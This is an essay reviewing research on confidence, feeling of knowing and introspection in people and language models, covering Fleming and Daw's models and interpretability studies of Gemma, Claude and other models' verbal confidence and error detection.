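People also seem to use the feeling as information about their memories, for example in deciding how long to search. But much of this evidence is correlational, and the influence can run in the other direction, as when the effort of studying an item seems to lower a student's judgment of learning. A better test might offer people a choice between a hint, such as the first letter of the answer, and a short lesson. The hint is most useful to someone who has the answer in memory but can't retrieve it. If people with a strong feeling of knowing preferred the hint even in a new kind of task, we could reasonably conclude that they were using the feeling as information about their memories.

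The feeling does worst when we try to separate knowledge from the cue. For the language model, Singh and colleagues recommend looking at cases with a long vector but no alteration, and cases with an alteration but no long vector. The equivalents for people are familiar questions they can't answer and unfamiliar questions they can. We already have evidence about the familiar questions, and the feeling tends to follow familiarity. Taken strictly, this suggests that the feeling is about familiarity.

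But we would reach the same conclusion about the photograph of the railway, where the viewer's experience varies with the blur rather than the distance. A state can evidently follow its cue in some cases and still be about something else. A fairer test seems to be whether a person can separate the cue from what it indicates when she has other evidence. Someone who remembers last night's quiz can lower her rating even though the question sounds as familiar as before. If the question also *feels* as promising as before, then only her judgment has changed while the familiarity stayed the same, and we would need some other reason to think that the feeling is about what she knows.

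## Whether confidence is a readout of the answer or a separate evaluation

Someone who discounts a question's familiarity because she heard it at last night's quiz is using information that played no part in making it sound familiar. Confidence in an answer might involve a similar separation. After answering "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital, a person could report how strongly that name came to mind, or she could check it against something else, such as her memory of the parliament building in Canberra. Researchers call her confidence first-order if it is a readout of the answer's strength, and second-order if it comes from a partly separate evaluation. These terms describe how she computes her confidence, not whether it is about her own mind.

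A 2012 overview, *Metacognition*, describes both approaches. Kepecs and Mainen equate confidence with the evidence for one choice over another. Yeung and Summerfield give a central role to what happens after the decision, and treat confidence and error detection as the same kind of judgment.

### Fleming and Daw's three models

*Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) compares three models of confidence. Suppose a person has to decide whether some dots on a screen are moving left or right. Let *d* be the true direction (−1 for left, 1 for right), *a* her choice and *x* the evidence behind it, a noisy number with mean *d* and variance σ². She chooses right if *x* is positive and left otherwise. Her confidence *z* is the probability that her choice is correct (*a* = *d*), given whatever evidence her confidence draws on.

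In the first-order model, her confidence draws on the same evidence as her choice. If the two directions are equally likely and the noise is normal, this works out as

*z* = 1 / (1 + exp(−2|*x*|/σ²)).

This can never fall below 0.5. Any evidence that would make her doubt "right" would already have made her choose "left".

In the post-decisional model, further evidence *n* arrives after the choice, and she adds it to what she had:

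*z* = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*a*(*x* + *n*)/σ²)).

Suppose σ² = 1 and *x* = 0.3. She chooses right with a confidence of 0.65. If *n* then turns out to be −0.8, the total is −0.5 and her confidence falls to 0.27, so she now thinks she has probably made a mistake.

In the second-order model, her confidence draws on separate evidence *y*, which may correlate with *x* but isn't the same. The part of her that computes confidence has no access to *x* itself, only to the choice that *x* led to. It gives each possible direction *d* a weight,

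*w*(*d*) = P(*y* | *d*) × P(*a* | *y*, *d*),

and her confidence is the share of the total weight that belongs to the direction she chose:

*z* = *w*(*a*) / (*w*(*a*) + *w*(−*a*)).

P(*y* | *d*) measures how well the separate evidence fits a direction. P(*a* | *y*, *d*) is the probability that she would have made this choice if that were the true direction. To calculate it, the system has to average over the values *x* might have had, so it needs an estimate of how noisy her decisions are and how closely *x* and *y* correlate. If *x* and *y* correlate perfectly and are equally noisy, *y* is the same as *x* and the model reduces to the first-order one.

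Fleming and Daw introduce the second-order model with an example in which one person makes a choice and another says how likely it is to be right. They propose that a person judging her own choice does the same calculation about herself. This proposal is a little like Carruthers's view that we interpret ourselves as we interpret others, but the mathematics doesn't require a concept of belief or knowledge.

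### Detecting one's own error

A simpler example shows what separate evidence adds. Suppose that a person has to choose between Canberra and Sydney. Her choice rests on a signal that is right 80% of the time, and her confidence can also use an independent signal that is right 90% of the time. If both signals favour the city she chose, the probability that she is correct is

(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.72/0.74 ≈ 0.97.

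If the second signal favours the other city, it is

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08/0.26 ≈ 0.31.

A pure readout of the first signal would give a confidence of 0.80 every time. With a second signal, confidence is 0.97 when the two agree and 0.31 when they disagree, which averages 0.80 over many questions. Both methods are perfectly calibrated, but only the person with two signals can tell which of her answers are probably wrong. The signals disagree on 26% of questions, and if she changed her answer on all of these, her accuracy would rise from 80% to 90%.

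The second signal has to be quite good for this to work. If it were right only 70% of the time, disagreement would lower her confidence to 0.63, so she would have some doubts but no reason to switch. (When signals vary in strength, an unusually strong second signal can still overturn a weak first one.)

This is why Fleming and Daw treat error detection as a signature of separate evidence. People in simple laboratory tasks often signal a mistake very soon after making it, before anyone tells them, and the first-order model can't explain this. People's confidence also tends to rise with the strength of the stimulus when they are right and fall with it when they are wrong, but this pattern is much less useful as evidence because all three models reproduce it.

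The second-order model also predicts that people will use their own choices as evidence, because a choice reveals something about *x* that they can't otherwise access. In the post-decisional model the choice adds nothing, since the later evidence already includes *x*. Two experiments in *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* support the second-order prediction, finding that people's confidence tracked their accuracy more efficiently when they had information about their own action. The model also predicts that this information will lower confidence overall, but that happened in only one experiment.

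When a question has only two possible answers, confidence below 0.5 in one means that the other is more likely. This doesn't hold when there are more possible answers, as in the open questions that language models usually answer. Someone who gives Canberra a probability of 0.4, Sydney 0.35 and Melbourne 0.25 can answer "Canberra" and correctly add that she is probably wrong, using only the evidence behind her answer. But she would need further evidence or further thought to come to prefer Sydney.

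### Where a language model's confidence comes from

In a language model, the obvious candidate for a first-order signal is the token log-probability, the logarithm of the probability the model gave each token of its answer. The confidence the model states in words or numbers, which researchers call verbal confidence, could be a report of these log-probabilities or the result of a separate evaluation.

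In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) investigated this mainly in Gemma 3 27B, a model developed by their employer, Google DeepMind. Outsiders can inspect and alter the model's internal activity. Gemma first answered trivia questions. The researchers then showed it each question with its own answer, followed by a line break, and then asked it to choose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

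The line break is important because a language model processes text in order, and its activity at each token can depend only on that token and earlier ones. At the line break, its activity can reflect the question and the answer but not the request for a rating. So if Gemma works out its confidence only when it reaches the request, there should be no confidence signal at the line break to interfere with. The researchers tried five kinds of interference:

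- In steering, they took the average difference in activity between questions with high and low confidence and added it to the activity at one token. Adding it at the line break raised Gemma's confidence, and subtracting it lowered it.
- In patching, they replaced the answer with uninformative average values, which reduced confidence to the lowest level, and then restored the original activity at one token. Restoring it at the line break recovered about 24% of the lost confidence.
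- In noising, they replaced the activity at one token with an average over many questions. Doing this at the line break partly disrupted the ratings.
- In swapping, they moved the activity at the line break from one question to another. Activity from a low-confidence question lowered confidence in a high-confidence answer, and the reverse swap raised it, although the question and answer on the page stayed the same.
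- In attention-blocking, they prevented one token from drawing on another. Blocking the last token of the prompt, where Gemma produces its rating, from drawing on the line break changed about 21% of ratings. Blocking it from drawing on the question and answer changed only about 10%, no more than a control.

Interfering with the token right after the line break had almost no effect in any of these experiments. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that Gemma forms its confidence just after the answer, stores it at the line break and retrieves it when the request comes. Steering also worked best earlier in Gemma's 62 layers for the line break (layers 21–25) than for the last token (layers 30–35), which fits this order.

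The swapping experiment is probably the most convincing, because it is hard to explain if the line break carries only the content of the answer. If it did, activity from another question should disrupt the rating in much the same way whether that question had high or low confidence. The attention-blocking result is less secure because it comes from a shortened prompt, and blocking the same connection in the original prompt had no effect. The researchers suggest that the information instead passed through some of the hundred or more tokens in between. This is plausible, since blocking every later token from attending to the line break did change about 20% of ratings.

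They also describe the evaluation as automatic. But the prompt began by telling Gemma that it would see a question and an answer it had given before, which might have encouraged it to assess the answer. The experiments show that the evaluation happens before the request for a rating, but they don't show that it happens whenever Gemma answers a question.

Most of the results held for mathematical and multiple-choice questions, and for two other models. Steering had weaker effects in Qwen 2.5 7B. In Magistral Small 24B, which reasons in writing before it answers, patching and swapping worked, but noising at the line break had no more effect than the control. Information about confidence had built up during the written reasoning, so the model could presumably recover it from there.

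### How much log-probabilities explain

A model could form its confidence just after the answer and still be reading out log-probabilities. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues summarised the log-probabilities of each answer in six ways, including their mean, minimum and variance. Together these explained 10% of the variance in Gemma's verbal confidence. Gemma's activity at the line break explained a further 38%.

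Some of the gap may arise because log-probabilities measure the likelihood of exact wording. A model that is certain the president was Kennedy but divides its probability between "Kennedy" and "John F. Kennedy" will give each answer a lower log-probability than its certainty would suggest. A first-order signal that ignored differences in wording might predict verbal confidence better.

Evidence that doesn't depend on log-probabilities comes from interventions at the token just before the answer. The activity there directly produces the answer's first token, so if confidence were a readout of the signal behind the answer, changing that activity should change confidence. Steering, patching and noising it all left confidence unchanged. That activity also explained only about 20% of the variance in verbal confidence, compared with about 75% for activity at the line break in the same analysis.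 This is good evidence that Gemma's confidence depends on something that happens after it starts to answer.

However, a separate evaluation needn't be a better one. We can measure how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones by the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. That probability was 0.71 for Gemma's verbal confidence and 0.75 for the mean log-probability. So some of the extra 38% may reflect biases or irrelevant features of the question rather than extra insight into whether the answer is correct.

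### Confidence and the decision not to answer

A model's confidence is higher-order in the functional sense if it regulates what the model does, whatever the confidence represents. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether models use their confidence to decide when not to answer. They gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. They measured confidence by the probability of the chosen option, adjusted to improve its calibration, and by a verbal rating in a separate pass. Then they asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

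GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it did so on 56.6% of them and got 69.1% of the rest right. A rise of 0.1 in its earlier confidence, measured as a probability, made it about 12 percentage points less likely to abstain. This effect was about ten times as large as those of the other predictors, which included how hard the question was and how easy it was to find relevant information on Wikipedia.

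The researchers then steered Gemma on 500 questions. It abstained on 28.2% of them without steering, 66.5% under the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% under the strongest steering towards high confidence. They attributed about 67% of this effect to a shift in confidence between the real answers and the abstention option, and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision.

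The steering effect is large but hard to interpret. The researchers built the steering direction by comparing questions on which Gemma strongly preferred a real answer to abstaining with questions on which it only slightly did. Adding this direction just before Gemma answers could push it away from option 5 (abstaining) without changing its confidence. The 67% figure is also hard to interpret. Gemma always picks the most probable option, so it abstains exactly when abstaining is more probable than every real answer. A measure of how the gap between those probabilities changes is bound to explain much of the change in abstention.

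In a further experiment, researchers told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, but it was very cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only about 46%.

The results on verbal confidence bear most directly on separate evaluation. Verbal confidence was worse than the probability-based measure at separating right answers from wrong ones, and the two correlated only modestly (about 0.3 to 0.4). Yet in all four models, each helped predict abstention after the researchers controlled for the other. They interpret this as a sign that the decision whether to abstain draws on an evaluative signal as well as the signal that produces the answer.

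But we would expect the same result from two imperfect measures of a single signal. Two imprecise thermometers in the same room predict the temperature better together than either does alone, because their errors partly cancel out. The researchers found that Gemma's activity just before the answer predicted both measures, and that once they accounted for this activity, neither measure added much to predictions of the other. This is compatible with one signal that has several components, and the researchers acknowledge that their results don't uniquely establish a second-order interpretation. The study gives good reason to think that confidence affects whether models answer, but it provides less evidence about whether that confidence comes from a separate evaluation.

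### Finding and correcting mistakes

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested the signature that Fleming and Daw's models suggest. Gemma answered 7,227 trivia questions and rated its confidence. The researchers then showed it each of its answers, asked whether that answer was correct, and finally asked it to answer again.

Gemma accepted 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones, so it rejected about a third of its mistakes. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% on the second attempt. The improvement can't be due to luck in sampling, because Gemma had given its most probable answer the first time, with no random sampling.

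A first-order system could reject its own answer to an open question, because the most probable answer can still be probably wrong, as the example with three cities shows. The researchers' argument that such a system could never conclude it had made a mistake, because its signal always favours the answer it chose, is therefore not quite right for open questions. But the system's rejections would then follow the log-probabilities, and Gemma's mostly didn't. On the same scale as before, an answer's mean log-probability scored 0.67 at predicting whether Gemma would accept it, and adding verbal confidence raised this to 0.83. Among wrong answers, log-probability was useless (0.48), while verbal confidence scored 0.74.

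The improvement on the second attempt is weaker evidence. Gemma's first answers were only a few tokens long because the researchers had told it not to reason or explain, but its second answers often included some reasoning. It may have corrected some mistakes because it had more room to work out the answer, rather than because it had already detected them.

When the researchers replaced the activity at the answer with average values, Gemma could no longer tell its right answers from its wrong ones, but restoring the original activity at the line break brought back most of this ability. Adding noise at the line break alone had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carried the same information. Among wrong answers, activity at the line break predicted with a score of 0.96 which ones Gemma would reject, compared with 0.72 for the best combination of log-probability and verbal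 confidence. Gemma's stated confidence therefore leaves out much of the information in its activity about whether it will reject an answer.

That activity also partly predicted which mistakes Gemma would later correct. Among the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, the activity scored 0.61, while Gemma's stated confidence and other outputs did no better than chance. The researchers conclude that the activity encodes whether Gemma has the knowledge to fix its answer. The effect was small in this experiment but larger in others.

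### An evaluation of the model or of the text?

Together, the studies make it likely that Gemma's verbal confidence is more than a readout of the signal behind its answer. The claim that Gemma represents its own state goes further than this.

Kumaran and colleagues offer several reasons to take that step, at least part of the way. When Gemma rates an answer, it has to evaluate its own earlier output, which they regard as a hallmark of second-order processing. The evaluation draws on Gemma's internal activity at the answer, affects whether Gemma stands by the answer, and contains hints about whether it could find a better one. Whether Gemma could find a better answer is a fact about Gemma that no one could learn just by reading "Sydney".

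But the researchers themselves describe Gemma as evaluating the fit between question and answer. Whether "Sydney" is the right answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" is a fact about the text and about Australia. A teacher who marks "Sydney" wrong needn't be thinking about anyone's mind, even if she's marking her own old exam. Peters and Azimi Asrari say that a higher-order representation might be about how strong or noisy a first-order one is, or whether it came from the outside world or from imagination. A representation that "Sydney" doesn't fit the question doesn't seem to be about anything of this kind.

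An experiment by Kumaran and colleagues strengthens this objection. They showed Gemma wrong answers that another model had made up, labelled "the candidate's answer". Gemma accepted 31% of the plausible ones, 11% of those that were on topic but clearly wrong, and 2% of those unrelated to the question. It accepted 59% of its own wrong answers. A classifier trained on Gemma's activity to predict its verdicts on its own answers also worked fairly well on the other model's clearly wrong answers (0.84). Gemma therefore seems to evaluate its own answers and another model's in much the same way.

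Using the same method for oneself and others doesn't by itself prevent a judgment from being higher-order. But when Anna and Ben both judged from Anna's face that she knew an answer, they were attributing knowledge to someone, whereas Gemma's verdicts on its own answers and the candidate's are most obviously judgments that an answer is right or wrong. The gap between 59% and 31% may mean that Gemma treats its own answers differently, but it could also arise because Gemma's own mistakes are the wrong answers it finds most plausible. A fairer test would show Gemma the same wrong answer twice, once as its own and once as someone else's.

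The evidence about correction is the best reply to the objection. After Gemma made up an answer, its activity at the line break predicted quite well (0.81 to 0.86) whether it would go on to give the right one, which depends on what Gemma knows. However, the activity could predict this because Gemma has already begun to retrieve "Canberra", in which case the activity would represent Australia's capital rather than Gemma's ability to name it. We would also need to know whether Gemma uses this information, since the same study found that information can be present at a token without affecting what Gemma does.

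Another result points the other way. The researchers asked Gemma each question 20 times to estimate how reliably it could answer. The pattern of activity that best predicted this reliability was almost unrelated to the pattern that best predicted Gemma's verdict on a particular answer (their cosine similarity was 0.007, where 1 means the same and 0 means perpendicular). The researchers take this to show that the verdict isn't just a measure of how hard the question is. It also makes the verdict look less like a judgment about whether Gemma knows the answer. The comparison is rough, though, because the patterns that predicted verdicts on two different kinds of task had a similarity of only 0.13, and one of them still worked well on the other task.

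The example with two signals suggests a more direct way to separate the possibilities. Suppose the second signal, which is right 90% of the time, checks whether the answer fits the question. A system relying only on this check would have a confidence of 0.90 when the answer passed and 0.10 when it failed. It could detect its own errors without taking into account how reliable its answers usually are. The figure of 0.31 comes from also treating the original choice as evidence, weighted by its 80% accuracy. If the original choices were right 95% of the time, confidence after a failed check would be 0.68 instead.

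We could compare two subjects where the check is equally good but the model's first answers are more reliable in one. If the model only evaluated the fit between question and answer, its confidence after a failed check would be the same in both. If its confidence were higher in the subject where its answers were usually right, it would depend on a fact about the model that isn't in the text. Training could produce this dependence without giving the model any representation of its own reliability, just as an animal can learn to avoid a difficult test without representing its chance of passing. But the dependence would bring the model closer than error detection alone does to Fleming and Daw's second-order calculation, which needs an estimate of how noisy one's own decisions are.

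## Whether a language model's confidence depends on cues of its own

If a model's confidence depended on how reliable its answers usually are, it would depend on something that isn't in the question. But that cue wouldn't be private to the model, because a user who had kept a record of the model's answers would also know how reliable they are. Whether the confidence is about the model is therefore a separate question from whether it depends on cues that only the model has.

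Whether a judgment rests on cues private to the model is a separate question from whether it is about the model. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 that Canberra is the capital of Australia. The number comes from internal activity that someone reading the question can't see, but the judgment is about Australia. Now suppose a user shows the model that it got 90 of 100 geography questions right, and it concludes that it will probably get the next one right. That conclusion is about the model, but anyone who saw the score could have reached it.

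A model's cues can be more or less private, because someone who can ask the model the same question a hundred times knows more about it than someone who only reads the question. Confidence can also depend on internal activity without depending on private cues. When Kumaran and colleagues moved Gemma's activity from one question to another, its confidence changed although the text stayed the same. But that activity might have conveyed only that a question was obscure, which an outsider could often tell by reading it.

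### Predicting accuracy before answering

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tried to find out which cues models learn to use. They trained ten fairly small models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. The models made these predictions before answering, so the predictions were more like a feeling of knowing than confidence in an answer. The test questions covered different topics from the training questions.

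The correlation between the models' predictions and their accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 afterwards. Some of this improvement may come from a change in method, because the researchers first used the number a model wrote and later used a probe, a simple formula that computes a prediction from the model's activity. The training also left the models unable to answer questions, so each one was predicting the accuracy it had before training.

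The researchers defined accuracy on a question as the probability that the model gave to the correct option. They compared it with output consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are:

consistency = 1 − *H*/log *M*.

Here *M* is the number of options and *H* is the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.85 and the others 0.05 each. Its consistency is about 0.58 whichever option it favours, but its accuracy is 0.85 if it favours Canberra and 0.05 if it favours Sydney.

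On medical questions, one model's predictions of its own accuracy correlated 0.94 with its consistency but only 0.81 with its actual accuracy. It was far too confident on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. It also never predicted an accuracy below chance (25%), although its accuracy was often lower.

We would expect this from a model that simply took its own probabilities at face value. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gives to option *i*, it should think that option *i* is correct with probability *p*ᵢ, in which case its accuracy would be *p*ᵢ. Its expected accuracy is therefore

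*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₘ²,

where *m* is the number of options. This can never be less than 1/*m*, or 25% with four options. In the example above it is 0.73, even if the favoured option is Sydney. A model could make this calculation without knowing anything about how good it is at medicine or geography.

The same model did much better on arithmetic, where its predictions correlated 0.99 with its accuracy and 0.84 with its consistency. The arithmetic topics were also much more alike, since the model had trained on easy addition and subtraction and on harder multiplication, and was tested on easy multiplication. When Yax and colleagues tested models trained on arithmetic with questions about science or medicine, the predictions matched the models' consistency better than their accuracy. In general, the less a question resembled the training questions, the closer the prediction was to the model's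 consistency rather than its accuracy.

Yax and colleagues call the use of consistency "first-person" metacognition because the model reads out a property of its own state. They call the use of learned accuracy "third-person" because an observer could learn the same thing by watching the model answer questions. These names fit the difference in how private the information is, though an observer could also estimate consistency by asking the model the same question many times. They fit less well with what each judgment is about. A model that gives one drug a probability of 0.85 may only be representing which drug is right. A prediction based on past accuracy looks more like a judgment about the model, unless the model has merely learned that a type of task, such as multiplying large numbers, is hard.

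### Wrong answers that agree

Consistency among a model's answers can apparently raise its confidence even when none of them is right. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B to judge whether it could answer a question correctly. They measured its judgment by comparing the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". They also sampled 16 answers to each of 5,000 trivia questions and examined the 1,149 questions on which all 16 were wrong.

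The average judgment was 0.41 when the most common wrong answer made up no more than a fifth of the sample, and 0.81 when it made up at least four-fifths. The overall correlation was modest (0.24), and the group with the most agreement had only 31 questions.

This seems much like Koriat's finding that wrong letters raised the feeling of knowing, or the confidence people feel when only "Sydney" comes to mind. But Koriat's students reported the letters before making their ratings. The model made its judgment before answering, and the 16 answers came from separate runs, so its judgment couldn't have been based on their agreement. Presumably something in the model's activity both made it favour one answer and raised its judgment.

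Some of the cues that affected the model's judgment were visible to anyone who read the prompt. When Fu and colleagues added question-related words to the prompt, the average judgment was 0.67, compared with 0.18 for unrelated words. Related sentences containing false information raised it from 0.60 to 0.77, while accuracy fell slightly, from 40.8% to 39.7%. The contrast between related and unrelated words is hard to interpret, though, because unrelated words lowered the judgment without lowering accuracy. The oddness of the prompt may have lowered it.

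Fu and colleagues don't claim to have reproduced Koriat's process in a model. They trained the model to predict whether it would answer correctly, not to infer this from any particular cue. They also didn't run the same tests before training, so they can't say whether the training made the model sensitive to these cues.

In their other main experiment, they taught seven models new facts by fine-tuning them on the answers to trivia questions, without training them to judge what they knew. Accuracy rose in all seven, by between 2 and 12 percentage points, but six became worse at judging which questions they could answer. One model's score on this fell from 0.74 to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. The other five scores fell by only about 0.02 to 0.04.

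If a model had direct access to its own knowledge, its judgments should have changed as it learned. The result fits the view that models rely on cues, and that those cues became less informative. But the extra training could also have damaged a model's direct access to its knowledge, so the result doesn't rule out such access.

In a further experiment, Fu and colleagues gave a model three rounds of new facts. After the first round, they trained a component to judge what the model knew, then left the component unchanged. The component's score fell from 0.80 to 0.75, and the share of wrongly answered questions that it judged answerable rose from 46% to 75%. A component retrained after each round kept a score of about 0.80. The unchanged component may have done as well as it did because many questions stayed hard throughout, perhaps for any model.

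### Knowing oneself or knowing which questions are hard

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tried to separate a model's knowledge of itself from the knowledge all models share about which questions are difficult. They asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, and checked whether the models could. Suppose Claude says it can answer a question and Gemini says it can't. If each knows something about its own abilities, Claude should be more likely than Gemini to get it right.

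For models A and B, let *c* be 1 if a model says it can answer and 0 if not, and let *p* be 1 if it answers correctly and 0 if not. Moran and Whiting measured the correlation across questions between

*c*(A) − *c*(B) and *p*(A) − *p*(B).

If a question is so hard that both models correctly predict they will fail, both differences are zero, so detecting that the question is hard gives neither model an advantage.

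The average correlation, on a scale from −1 to +1, was 0.037 for general-knowledge questions and 0.025 for difficult mathematics problems. These small figures may overstate what the models knew about themselves, because a model that refused every question and always predicted that it would fail would seem to have excellent self-knowledge when compared with a model that usually succeeded. When Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar overall accuracy, the correlation disappeared on all but one benchmark.

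The exception was another set of mathematics problems, where the average was 0.072. Most of this came from pairs in which only one model had received training in written reasoning. The reasoning models had often solved the problem, or tried to, before saying whether they could. Moran and Whiting don't count this as metacognition, because they define individuated metacognition as assessing one's abilities without using them.

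That definition may be too narrow. On Koriat's account, a person trying to recall a name gets cues that other people lack. A model that tries a problem and gets stuck has likewise learned something about itself. However, the correlation wasn't significant when both models had received reasoning training, so the models' attempts may have revealed little beyond the general advantage of being able to reason.

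Moran and Whiting also compared a model's confidence with the average confidence of all the models. In six of seven comparisons, the average better predicted which questions the model would get right. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, for example, the average scored 0.75 and the model's own confidence 0.62. An average over 20 models contains less noise than the judgments of one, so a model could have private information and still predict its own answers less well than the average does.

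Moran and Whiting's models resemble Koriat's students in their first round of study, when the students relied mostly on a cue that anyone could see. The students later gained private cues from their earlier attempts, but the models had no chance to do so.

The first-round ratings were still answers to a question about the student's own memory. Similarly, a model could rely entirely on shared difficulty and still be judging itself. "This question is hard, so I'll probably fail" is about the speaker, even if everyone else could say the same. Moran and Whiting's result is therefore evidence against private cues, but not against the model's judgments being about itself.

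The result also covers only yes-or-no answers. Two models that both say "yes" count as equally confident, even if one is nearly certain and the other almost said "no". In a more sensitive experiment, researchers could teach two copies of the same model different sets of facts, matched for difficulty. If each copy became more confident only about the facts it had learned, shared difficulty couldn't explain the difference. The copies would have to be using cues that reflected their own knowledge, though this wouldn't show whether they were judging their knowledge or just the facts.

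### Models that predict themselves

Some experiments suggest that a model can judge its own behaviour and preferences better than outsiders can, but they don't concern its confidence. Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own responses to hypothetical prompts. According to Singh and colleagues, these models predicted their own responses better than other models that had the same information about that behaviour. Comșa and Shanahan note that the advantage was small and held only for short tasks.

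A model asked for the first letter of the answer it would give if asked for Australia's capital might simulate itself, working out "Canberra" internally and then reporting the C. Singh and colleagues accept that this would give the model privileged access, but point out that it needn't represent any of its own states, since the simulation could consist entirely of thoughts about Australia.

Even so, the prediction "my answer would begin with C" seems to be about the model. Byrne's method for knowing one's own beliefs also starts from a thought about the world. If a person can reach a thought about herself this way, a model's use of simulation doesn't show that its prediction is only about Australia. But it does mean that a correct prediction isn't enough to show the model was monitoring itself.

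Dillon Plunkett and colleagues tested language models' reports about preferences. They fine-tuned two OpenAI models to make choices for 100 imaginary people, for example between flats that differed in five features. The researchers randomly chose how much each feature mattered to each person and never stated these weights in the training data. When asked how much weight they gave each feature, the models gave reports that correlated 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that actually explained their choices. Models without the training guessed the intended weights poorly, with correlations of 0.10 and −0.01.

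The models couldn't have worked out their weights by looking back at their choices, because the researchers asked for the reports in separate conversations. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training might have stored facts about the models' preferences, which the models later recalled without monitoring any decision. That would explain how the models knew their preferences, but their reports would still be about themselves.

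### Three standards for introspection

Whether any of this counts as introspection depends on the standard. Comșa and Shanahan require only an accurate report of an internal state that the state itself helped to cause. They would also count a model as introspecting if it sampled several answers to a question, compared them and reported low confidence because the answers disagreed. The model's access need not be private, since a user could sample and compare the answers too.

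Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think this standard is too weak. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. The man correctly reports that he has a fever, and the fever helped cause his report, but he hasn't introspected. They propose that a system introspects only if it learns about its internal states by a process that is more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

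This matters in practice because we have no reason to ask the model for a report that an outsider could produce just as easily. The requirement doesn't concern what the report is about, though, since the man's report is about his own body whether he reads the thermometer or feels hot.

Song and colleagues tested Comșa and Shanahan's example of a model reporting its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. They asked four models to write a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then say whether their temperature was high or low. Some prompts asked for a factual sentence or a crazy one. The models nearly always said "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting.

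In a second study, models judged the temperature behind sentences that they or other models had written. They did no better than chance, and a model that had just written a sentence judged its temperature no better than another model did. This is good evidence that the models had no privileged access to their temperature, but weaker evidence about whether they have privileged access to what they know. Temperature is set by someone else and takes effect only at the last step, when the system turns the model's output into probabilities. A model could be unable to detect it but still have useful private cues about whether it knows the capital of Australia.

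Singh and colleagues require privileged access and what they call "second-order computation", meaning that the report must come from a representation whose content concerns another of the model's states or processes. In the terms used here, this is higher-order content. The name "second-order computation" is a little misleading, because a computation that takes an internal state as its input isn't enough. Every layer of a language model after the first does that. A model that classifies a film review as positive uses its own internal states, but it is judging the review. A language model could therefore have a second-order model of confidence without higher-order content.

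By this standard, a model introspects only if it both has private cues and uses them to represent itself. Singh and colleagues apply this standard to the idea that models have a special capacity to inspect their internal states. They accept that inferring one's own states the way one infers other people's, as Carruthers describes, is also a kind of introspection and is easier to achieve. A model that fails their test might therefore still be able to judge its own knowledge.

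### Classifiers that see only the input

Singh and colleagues reexamined experiments in which models seemed to report their internal activity. Li Ji-An and colleagues had divided sentences into two groups according to the activity each sentence produced in a model. The model learned from labelled examples to predict the group of a new sentence. Because the labels were based on the model's own activity, its predictions looked like reports about its own states.

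But the sentences described actions that were either ethical or unethical, and the labels often followed that difference. When Singh and colleagues used randomised labels to find a new pattern of activity, the pattern was just as real but no longer matched anything obvious in the sentences. The model's accuracy fell to about what it would have achieved by always choosing the more common label. When the labels came from the main pattern of variation in the activity, a simple classifier given only the unprocessed input predicted them at least as well as the model did.

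They found something similar in an experiment by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues on conflicting beliefs. A model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France might be given a text in which the capital is Rome. The researchers measured how strongly the model's activity favoured each city and asked the model to predict the result. Llama 3 70B chose among three categories for the strength of its original belief and was right 46% of the time. A classifier given only the words "France" and "Rome", not the text itself, was right 50% of the time.

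These controls show that the original tasks didn't require private cues. They don't show that the models used only public ones, because two methods can be equally accurate and still work differently. The experiment with randomised labels is stronger evidence that the models used only public cues, since they performed badly when the public cue was removed.

### Injected concepts

In *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models* (2025), Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, used a method that avoids this problem. He added a pattern representing a concept to a model's activity. He told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and asked whether it detected one. Some of Anthropic's Claude models correctly reported injections some of the time and rarely reported one that hadn't happened.

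The case for calling this introspective awareness is fairly strong. Someone who reads only the prompt can't tell whether an injection has taken place. The model also gives its verdict at the start of its reply, so it can't infer the injection by noticing that it keeps writing about apples. Singh and colleagues agree that the experiment meets the condition of privileged access.

Singh and colleagues doubt that the model detects the injection itself. In Lindsey's experiment, the trials in which the model's activity had been altered were also the only unusual ones, so its reports could not show which of the two it had detected. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third condition, in which they did not alter the activity but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept and related everything to it. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B had reproduced Lindsey's result, but both also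 often described the trials in this third condition as injections.

That alone isn't very damaging, because the models could choose only between an injection and no intervention, and a person who had just read that she was obsessed with apples might also choose the injection. But the models still failed when they could answer that someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed near chance and chose the injection too often, while Qwen was strongly biased toward answering that nothing had happened.

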